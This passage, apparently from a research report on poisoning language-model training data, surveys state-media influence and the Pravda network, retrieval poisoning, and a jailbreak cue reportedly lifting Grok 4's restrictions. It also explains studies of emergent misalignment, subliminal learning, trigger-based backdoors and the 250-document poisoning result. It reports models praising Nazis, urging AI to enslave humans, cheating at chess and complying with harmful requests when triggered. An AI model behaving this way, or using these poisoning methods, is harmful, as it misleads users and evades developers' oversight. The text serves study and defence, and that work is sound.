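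The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has looked for the network in sources of training data, including Wikipedia. In March 2025, its *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported that Wikipedia articles often cited the network's domains. An editor who relies on one of the network's pages may repeat its claims in a Wikipedia article. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, and blocking the network's own domains would not remove those claims.

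The other is Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use as raw material for pretraining. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, from April 2026, counted 37 pages from the network's English-language site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a full directory of them, though ordinary news sites do that too.

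The 40,000 pages are spread over many releases of Common Crawl. Even if they were all in one release, which holds about two billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. As with the medical falsehoods, the network's share of the text on a given subject matters more, but DFRLab did not measure that.

Developers also filter Common Crawl before they train on it, so DFRLab tried to find out what a model had learned. It used Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B, in the version without post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. A model can do this only if it has memorised the article, usually because its training data contained many copies.

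| Material | In Common Crawl? | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No real test, because most pages are newer than the model's data |
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
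| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites | Yes, but without their text | No |
| Press release from Chinese state television | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |

The Glassbridge pages are empty in Common Crawl's archive because their text loads only after a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. The operators apparently did not design their sites with crawlers in mind.

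DFRLab's results show that the model's training data almost certainly contained the RT article or copies of it, but DFRLab gave no evidence that anybody had planted the article to influence a model. RT is a well-known outlet that publishes openly for human readers, and any large collection of news would include some of its articles. The results therefore don't support DFRLab's broader conclusion that training data for language models "has already been compromised".

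It also did not test whether the article changed the model's answers. A model may reproduce a false article and still label the story false in its answers, because its training data also included the rebuttals. DFRLab thought the article could have an outsized influence because little non-Russian reporting covered the subject. This is plausible but needs a separate test.

There is no result for the Pravda network itself, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The Russian operation whose pages the model could not reproduce had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, which suggests that propaganda in the archive does not always affect a model. This is not conclusive, because a model can be influenced by text that it hasn't memorised word for word.

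DFRLab also cited Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison a large model. Those documents were designed to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, so the number can't be applied to ordinary propaganda, which competes with other text on the same subject.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions from its training data. They believed they were the first to filter out state propaganda in this way. Other developers may do the same without announcing it, which would make the Pravda network less effective than its size suggests.

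The Pravda network does not clearly meet any of the criteria for a confirmed poisoning incident: intent, entry into an identifiable model's training data, and a measured effect. The intent is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has shown that an identifiable model trained on the network's pages, or that a model's answers changed as a result. There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes retrieve the pages and occasionally repeat their claims, but this is a problem with live search rather than training.

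### State media that models really have learned from

The best evidence that government messaging influences models through their training data concerns China and involves no known attack. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six linked studies, five of them about China.

The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and about 200,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched for long overlaps with these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions,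 the share with overlaps ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, where people had copied or quoted the official text. A developer who blocked every state outlet's domain, as TildeOpen's developers did with sanctioned domains, would have missed most of this material.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of phrases typical of the state material and checked whether they could supply the next ten. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

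### A pretraining experiment

Memorised phrases don't show that the material changes the opinions a model expresses, so Waight and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained on little Chinese text. One copy trained on the scripted news, a second on other articles from state-controlled media about the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of material. All three copies then went through standard post-training in English.

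The researchers asked each copy questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the original model. If the extra training had made no difference, each copy should have given the more pro-government answer about half the time. The first copy, trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, did so almost 80% of the time. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China a democratic country.

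The three-way comparison makes the experiment convincing. The random web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, so some of the effect comes from learning any Chinese text. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same events, which suggests that the official wording matters. The effect carried over to other languages and was largest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

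The experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary training in at least one respect. The model was trained on thousands of similar articles in a block near the end of its pretraining, whereas in commercial training such articles are scattered among billions of other pages. The researchers acknowledged that they could not know how closely their set-up resembled commercial training, and they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 as a check.

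### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

A model's answers in a language depend most on its training text in that language, so commercial models that had learned from the state material should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers, all translated into one language, without knowing the language of the prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government in 75.3% of pairs. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%.

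The pattern also appeared in three other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, and with questions that real users had asked. The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Models tended to give more favorable answers about a government in its own country's language if that country's press was less free. The researchers later repeated several of the tests on newer models for the project's website, and the main patterns held.

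These audits can't prove the cause. People who write in Chinese may praise their government for reasons other than state scripts, and the 37-country result is a correlation. Waight and colleagues said that no single study was decisive and based their case on all six together. That seems fair, because the pretraining experiment shows that the material can have the effect, the dataset search and the memorised phrases show that it is in training data, and the audits show the expected pattern.

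### Why influence is not the same as an attack

Data poisoning is deliberate by definition. Chinese officials scripted newspaper articles to influence Chinese readers, and began long before anyone trained a chatbot on them. Waight and colleagues compared the mechanism to data poisoning but noted that it "does not necessarily require intent", and believed the influence on language models so far had been unintentional. The case therefore fails the first part of the test for a confirmed incident, which is intent, though it comes close to meeting two other parts.

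A government that censors criticism by deleting it changes the balance of text on a subject without adding any. A search for planted documents would find nothing, because the bias comes partly from pages that no longer exist.

The balance can also shift because of decisions unrelated to propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, another large training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. These media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages, but within that share, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The jump at the end occurred mostly because independent broadcasters had started to block crawlers. Part of the rise depends on how outlets are classified. The researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year, but with the 2022 labels the proportion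 still rose from 33% to 82%.

State media make up a much larger share of the data in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% of those in Belarusian, and more than half of these pages came from controlled outlets. To influence a model's answers in such a language, a government would need to publish far less than in English.

Waight and colleagues warned that their findings give states a reason to start publishing articles to influence language models. Outsiders would find it very difficult to tell when this had happened, because the articles might look exactly the same as earlier ones.

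### Paid promotion and traps for crawlers

Companies also plant content to sell things. In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose firms that flood the web with promotional articles so that chatbots will recommend their clients. The Chinese press called this practice "poisoning AI". In one demonstration, the articles advertised a smart wristband that did not exist, and chatbots then recommended it.

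Both the intent and the effect are beyond doubt in this case. The recommendations appeared far too soon after the articles for any developer to have retrained a model on them, so the chatbots must have found the articles by live search, which makes this retrieval poisoning. The same articles could end up in later training data, though nobody has shown that they have.

Some opponents of AI companies want to damage their training data. Nepenthes, a program that an anonymous developer released in January 2025, traps crawlers that ignore a website's instructions to stay away. It generates an endless maze of linked pages and can fill them with meaningless text. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in early 2026, asks website owners to direct crawlers to code with subtle errors. The internet company Cloudflare offers a similar maze called AI Labyrinth, but fills it with accurate text to waste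 the crawlers' time without spreading falsehoods.

Nepenthes and Poison Fountain meet the first part of the test, since their makers openly want to harm models. No public evidence shows that their output has got into an identifiable model or made one worse. Ordinary quality filters catch meaningless text more easily than other kinds of poison. Competent-looking code with small mistakes would be harder to filter, but the web already contains a lot of faulty code that nobody planted.

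### Jailbreak texts that may have become triggers

A trigger might also form without anyone designing a backdoor. People who find ways around a chatbot's safety training often publish their prompts, known as jailbreaks, along with the answers they got. If a developer trains a model on those pages, the model could learn that a phrase typical of one author's jailbreaks usually comes before an unrestricted answer. The phrase alone would then be enough to get such an answer.

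In 2025, users reported that a short cue associated with a well-known jailbreak author was enough to make xAI's Grok 4 drop its restrictions. It is plausible that the model learned this behavior from the author's prompts, which had circulated widely on the social network X, a source of xAI's training data.

However, the reports do not establish this explanation. Grok can search X while it answers, so it may have looked up the author's posts and followed the instructions in them, which would be prompt injection. A proper test would switch off search, try other people's names, and compare the results with those from a model trained before the prompts appeared. The author's intent is also unclear, since someone who publishes a jailbreak usually wants other people to paste it into a chatbot. If the explanation is right, the model has a real backdoor from its training data, but probably not from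 a deliberate attack.

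## 2025: harmful effects from training data that looks harmless

If users were right about Grok 4, the model learned to link a cue with unrestricted answers without anyone intending it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 make such accidents more believable and show that a model can learn behaviour that appears in none of its training examples.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the security holes. They had adapted the examples from the data for *Sleeper Agents*. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in about 80% of tests, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing for journalists. Its output on subjects unrelated to programming included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice and suggestions that AI should enslave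 humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They found it in other models too, including the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. This is the best-known figure, but it comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) pointed out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower rate is a fairer guide to how the model usually behaved.

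Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure answers when the users in the data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from the malice implied by giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it. The variety of the data mattered too, since fine-tuning on only 500 different examples had little effect.

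The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. With the trigger, this model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than the model without a backdoor. Without the trigger, it gave such answers only about 0.1% of the time.

The triggered version would be more useful to an attacker because, like other backdoored models, it would pass ordinary tests. A developer who found the backdoor might think it affected only code.

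### How general is it?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. This helps attackers, because reviewers are also less likely to notice subtle errors.

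They then found that one feature of GPT-4o's internal activity, strongest on text by morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give such answers and who also behaves badly on other subjects.

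Visible misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the examples in a 6,000-example health advice dataset, or 75% in a code dataset of the same size, were bad. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code nearly eliminated it. Both results suggest that the attack is weak, although the internal feature was already more active when only 5% of the data was bad.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It generally appeared late in training, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They concluded that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training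 for too long.

That conclusion is too reassuring for poisoning in general, because insecure code seems to be a fairly weak cause of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which a 32-billion-parameter model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% misalignment after training on bad medical advice. A developer also has to know what to test for in order to stop training early.

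### Triggers that nobody chose

Developers rarely train on purely bad data, so in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and even at 90% the rate stayed below 0.4%. But when the researchers told the model trained on the 20% mixture to format its answers like code, 22.3% were misaligned.

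The format had become a trigger, although the researchers had not designed one. A dataset of recipes in which all the fish dishes, and no others, contained a poisonous ingredient also created an unintended trigger. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o trained on the dataset gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

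These results also cast some doubt on one of the original controls, training on insecure code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way behaved well on the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions imitated the wording of the training data. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

Later training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the code format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that format. This risk is small for a single answer, but perhaps not for a model that answers millions of questions a day.

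A tester who suspects part of a dataset should therefore ask unrelated questions in a form that resembles the suspect data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share the training data's task than to prompts that share its subject. If the bad data consists of summaries of legal documents, for instance, asking for summaries of other texts may reveal more than asking other legal questions.

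### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The flaws in insecure code are visible, but in July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible connection to that trait.

The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and step-by-step mathematics also transmitted traits. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers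 had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model, instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrase ordinary sentences about other subjects, and they kept only the faithful paraphrases. A student model trained on paraphrases from a teacher instructed to love dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was nearly as large (18 points) when the original sentences described dolphins as awful. It was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

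Backdoors can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on lists of numbers the teacher generated. The lists contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

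### Why the models must share a starting point

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the owl preference passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This is probably because the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to generate, in ways that depend on its weights. A student with the same original weights can most easily match those tendencies by shifting them in the same direction as the teacher's, so it acquires the trait too. In a different model, those numbers aren't connected to owls. The indirect poison in *Winter Soldier* relied on a similar idea, though it worked across models of different sizes.

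This condition rules out an attacker who posts text on the web and waits for a company to pretrain a new model on it, because the new model's weights don't exist yet and the attacker can't make a teacher from them. Open models are more exposed. Anyone can download one, give it a trait and publish its output as a training dataset, and other people may well fine-tune the same model on that dataset. A company could also spread a flaw by accident if it fine-tunes a model on the output of a flawed copy.

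The effect can be fragile even when the starting point is the same. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a very common method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights. Even then, it usually weakened or vanished if training and testing used different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). They could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original effect was reliable, because the company does not publish its methods.

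### An attack that crossed between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a deliberate attack. They largely removed the need for the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to share a starting point. Their poisoned data consisted of short answers to everyday requests, with references to the target removed. Training on data written by Google's Gemma 3 made GPT-4.1 and several other models more favourable to targets such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism and the United Kingdom.

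When asked for favourites, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 named Reagan in 74% of answers and Gemma 4 did so in 6%. Models trained on clean data never named him. Naming a favourite is much milder than sabotage, but the researchers also made a version that worked only with a trigger.

None of the 11 data-cleaning methods tested reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model given the attack's exact method and target. Another had a different model rewrite every answer. Either the signal is spread thinly across thousands of answers, or it lies in associations too weak for a judge to recognise in any single answer.

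An attacker would still need to supply much of the fine-tuning data. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the strength of the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for other backdoors. An attacker would more plausibly publish a whole dataset than slip a few examples into someone else's.

### When clean data makes the poison work

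Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the poison when the poisoned examples share a trigger. Earlier work on subliminal learning had found that replacing a quarter of the data with an unbiased teacher's output nearly eliminated the effect, as expected if the effect depends on the percentage of poisoned data.

In their main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts containing a particular name. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the teacher had written for other prompts without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined set answered in German in 72% of tests with the name and in none without it. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and 20 times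 as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

They found the same pattern in several other settings. All the rates below are for tests with the trigger present.

| Model and training data | Target behaviour | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 98.7% |
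| Qwen3-8B, outdated bird names | Writing as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, cheating on simple tasks | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Small image classifier, mislabelled digits | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment result matters most for safety but is also the weakest, because the model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before any fine-tuning. The trigger for the misalignment was an instruction that asked for the cheating. Developers sometimes add such instructions to bad examples as a precaution, so that the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and avoid it when the instruction is absent.

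Clarke and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the student links German with the name or with the number task, since the two always occur together in the poisoned data. The task makes up much more of each example, and linking German with it requires a smaller change to the model. That link has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean examples contain the same task without any influence from German, so only the name can explain the influence in the poisoned examples.

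They express this in a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present. p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

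Those figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the agreement doesn't confirm the explanation. The model also doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for Gemma without any clean data. Its prediction about unrelated data did hold in the German experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German.

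Clean data is therefore dangerous only if it resembles the poison but lacks the trigger and the trait, and only if there is enough poison to begin with, about 500 examples for Qwen in the German experiment. The language-model experiments used two small models and almost always LoRA, and the researchers did not test pretraining. An attacker would also have to guess what other data the developer would use, although that might be easy for a common kind of task.

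### What checking each example can miss

Most of these experiments were not designed as attacks, and they provide little evidence about how often poisoning happens or how easily an outsider could do it. They provide better evidence about whether inspection can catch harmful training data. Inspection can still catch some causes of emergent misalignment, since a security scanner can find insecure code and a doctor can find wrong medical advice. It fails against subliminal learning because no single list of numbers is suspicious. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

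Examining a dataset as a whole can reveal more. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained a teacher's number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered instruction named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had not passed the trait to a student, so developers could use it to identify data that might become harmful under a different training method.

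But the experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that this approach can fail too. A developer may train a small model on a supplier's dataset, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding clean data. It is safer to test a model trained on the final mixture, using prompts that imitate each of its sources. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that distinguish the sources before combining them, to leave fewer features that could become a trigger, but they have not tested this.

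Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Companies can do this for data they generate themselves, but it is much harder for text collected from the web, which rarely comes with a reliable record of whether a model wrote it, or which one.

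## October 2025: the finding that 250 documents can be enough

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues answered this question for one simple attack. Their team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. They found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size they pretrained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

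### Seventy-two models

The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study had found to make the best use of computing power. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. Because larger models also got more data, the effect of one could have hidden the effect of the other, so the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual data. They trained each of the resulting eight combinations of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

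The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared, as in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers can measure gibberish during pretraining. They could not have measured a jailbreak then, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, once with the trigger and once without, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the two sets. Perplexity, which Zhang and colleagues had also used, depends on the probabilities, p1 to pN, that a model gives to the N tokens of a text:

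perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The researchers had set the threshold for success by looking at samples, but rises that large leave little doubt that the backdoor was there. How often it worked is less clear, because the paper gives no attack success rate for this experiment. An average rise of 200 could mean that every answer became garbled, or that some became completely garbled while others stayed readable.

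The figure of 250 is also approximate, since it is just the middle of the three amounts the team tested. Charts published by Anthropic show that the two largest models began to write gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The true minimum in this set-up therefore lies between 100 and 250, and may be slightly lower for larger models. Training on 250 poisoned documents also had less effect on the smallest model, which ended with a rise of about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended with similar rises.

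### From documents to percentages

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's data that was. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack required the same share of the data for every model as for the smallest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
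|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The same 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model. Under the older view, an attacker would have had to write more than 20 times as much to poison the largest model as to poison the smallest.

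This study's results are also closer to the earlier study's when poisoning is measured in tokens rather than as a share of the training data. The lowest poisoning rate that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues was about six times the rate that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but it amounted to only 2.4 times as many poisoned tokens.

### Why more clean text did not help

The percentage of poisoned data probably matters little when the trigger is rare, because clean data then does little to counteract the poisoned data. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples of how to behave normally after seeing it. A billion more clean tokens would teach the model other things but barely change its response to the trigger. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

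Model size might also play a part. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, as Bowen and colleagues had argued, and this could offset any dilution by extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data test this best, because they changed only the amount of data. In those runs, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. But they cover only a fourfold range of data, so the evidence for the full twentyfold range comes from models that also differed in size.

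During training, a model adjusts its weights once after processing each batch of examples. Souly and colleagues hypothesized that a model learns the backdoor only after a certain number of these adjustments on batches containing poison. If 1,000 poisoned examples each fall into a different batch, the model makes 1,000 such adjustments, but if they fill two batches of 500, it makes only two.

Their tests fitted this, since models needed more poisoned examples when those examples were packed densely into batches. This effect would make little difference in a real attack on pretraining, because the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so practically every poisoned document had a batch to itself. The number of steps cannot be the only factor, because one model learned a different backdoor in four steps when every example in those batches was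 poisoned. The researchers left the question for future work.

### Switching from English to German

Any model can produce gibberish, so the team also tried a backdoor that required coherent text. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to switch from English to German. To save money, the team resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model from EleutherAI with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved partway through, rather than training a model from scratch.

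The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of the examples. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched to German about equally often, whatever the rate. The timing of the poisoning also made little difference. The attack success rate was high after four fully poisoned batches whether they came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end, so earlier training on clean text did not protect the model.

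Clean accuracy did not fall, but near-trigger accuracy did at first, because some models also switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this but weakened the real backdoor only slowly. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*. A backdoor planted early in pretraining could therefore become harder to trigger by accident by the time anyone tests the model.

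### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The next tests targeted a more harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. When they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the pretraining runs in one respect, because the amount of data varied a hundredfold while the model stayed the same.

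OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results through the company's fine-tuning service. In the German experiment, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The researchers fitted an equation to these results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

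Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. The constants are too heavily rounded to predict exact counts, but the equation shows what "near-constant" means. To keep the success rate at 80% as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker would need about 17% more poisoned examples. If the poisoned share of the dataset had to stay the same, the attacker would need 100 times as many. Souly and colleagues warned that other equations could fit the data about as well.

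The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the rest of the training stays the same. Changing how strongly training adjusted GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights moved the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The team also tested only supervised fine-tuning, not preference data, so the 5% threshold that Rando and Tramèr found for chatbots may still be a matter of percentage rather than count.

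### How long the backdoors lasted

Continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. How fast it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last longest. In Llama, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

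A small experiment in the paper's appendix had a larger effect. The researchers simulated safety training by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to almost zero. This training directly targeted the planted behaviour, as real safety training targets compliance with harmful requests. A developer who did not suspect a language-switching backdoor would have no reason to use such data, so the experiment is weak evidence about behaviours that safety training does not target.

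The team did not post-train the 72 gibberish models. Zhang and colleagues had found that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training, but with more poison and less training data than a large model would normally get. Souly and colleagues acknowledged this gap and wrote that they had not demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

### What the headlines left out

Much of the coverage presented a result about particular models as a rule about all models. Futurism reported in *Eat This, Trust Me* that "even far bigger models" needed just a few hundred documents. That is true if "far bigger" means 13 billion parameters rather than 600 million, but many readers will have thought of the models behind popular chatbots. The Independent asked Google and OpenAI for comment, although the researchers had not pretrained either company's models on poisoned data.

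Davies and Gal, who worked on the study with Souly and colleagues, encouraged this reading when they wrote on their Oxford group's website that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* was more careful and referred to "every model we tested". Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

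Commercial models are trained on far more data than the models in the study. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens would be 38 times as large as the biggest one tested, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of it. Even small models now often train on far more than the study's 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, trained on about two trillion tokens, roughly 14 times as many as the study's model of that size. The number of documents needed may well stay the same at that scale, since it barely changed over the range tested, but nobody has published an experiment that checks this.

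The target behaviour limits the finding more than size does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Later evidence supports that caution. Hu and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a harmful action in agents, and the attack worked in none of their tests after full post-training, though they trained only one model for each setting.

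### Count and percentage in 2026

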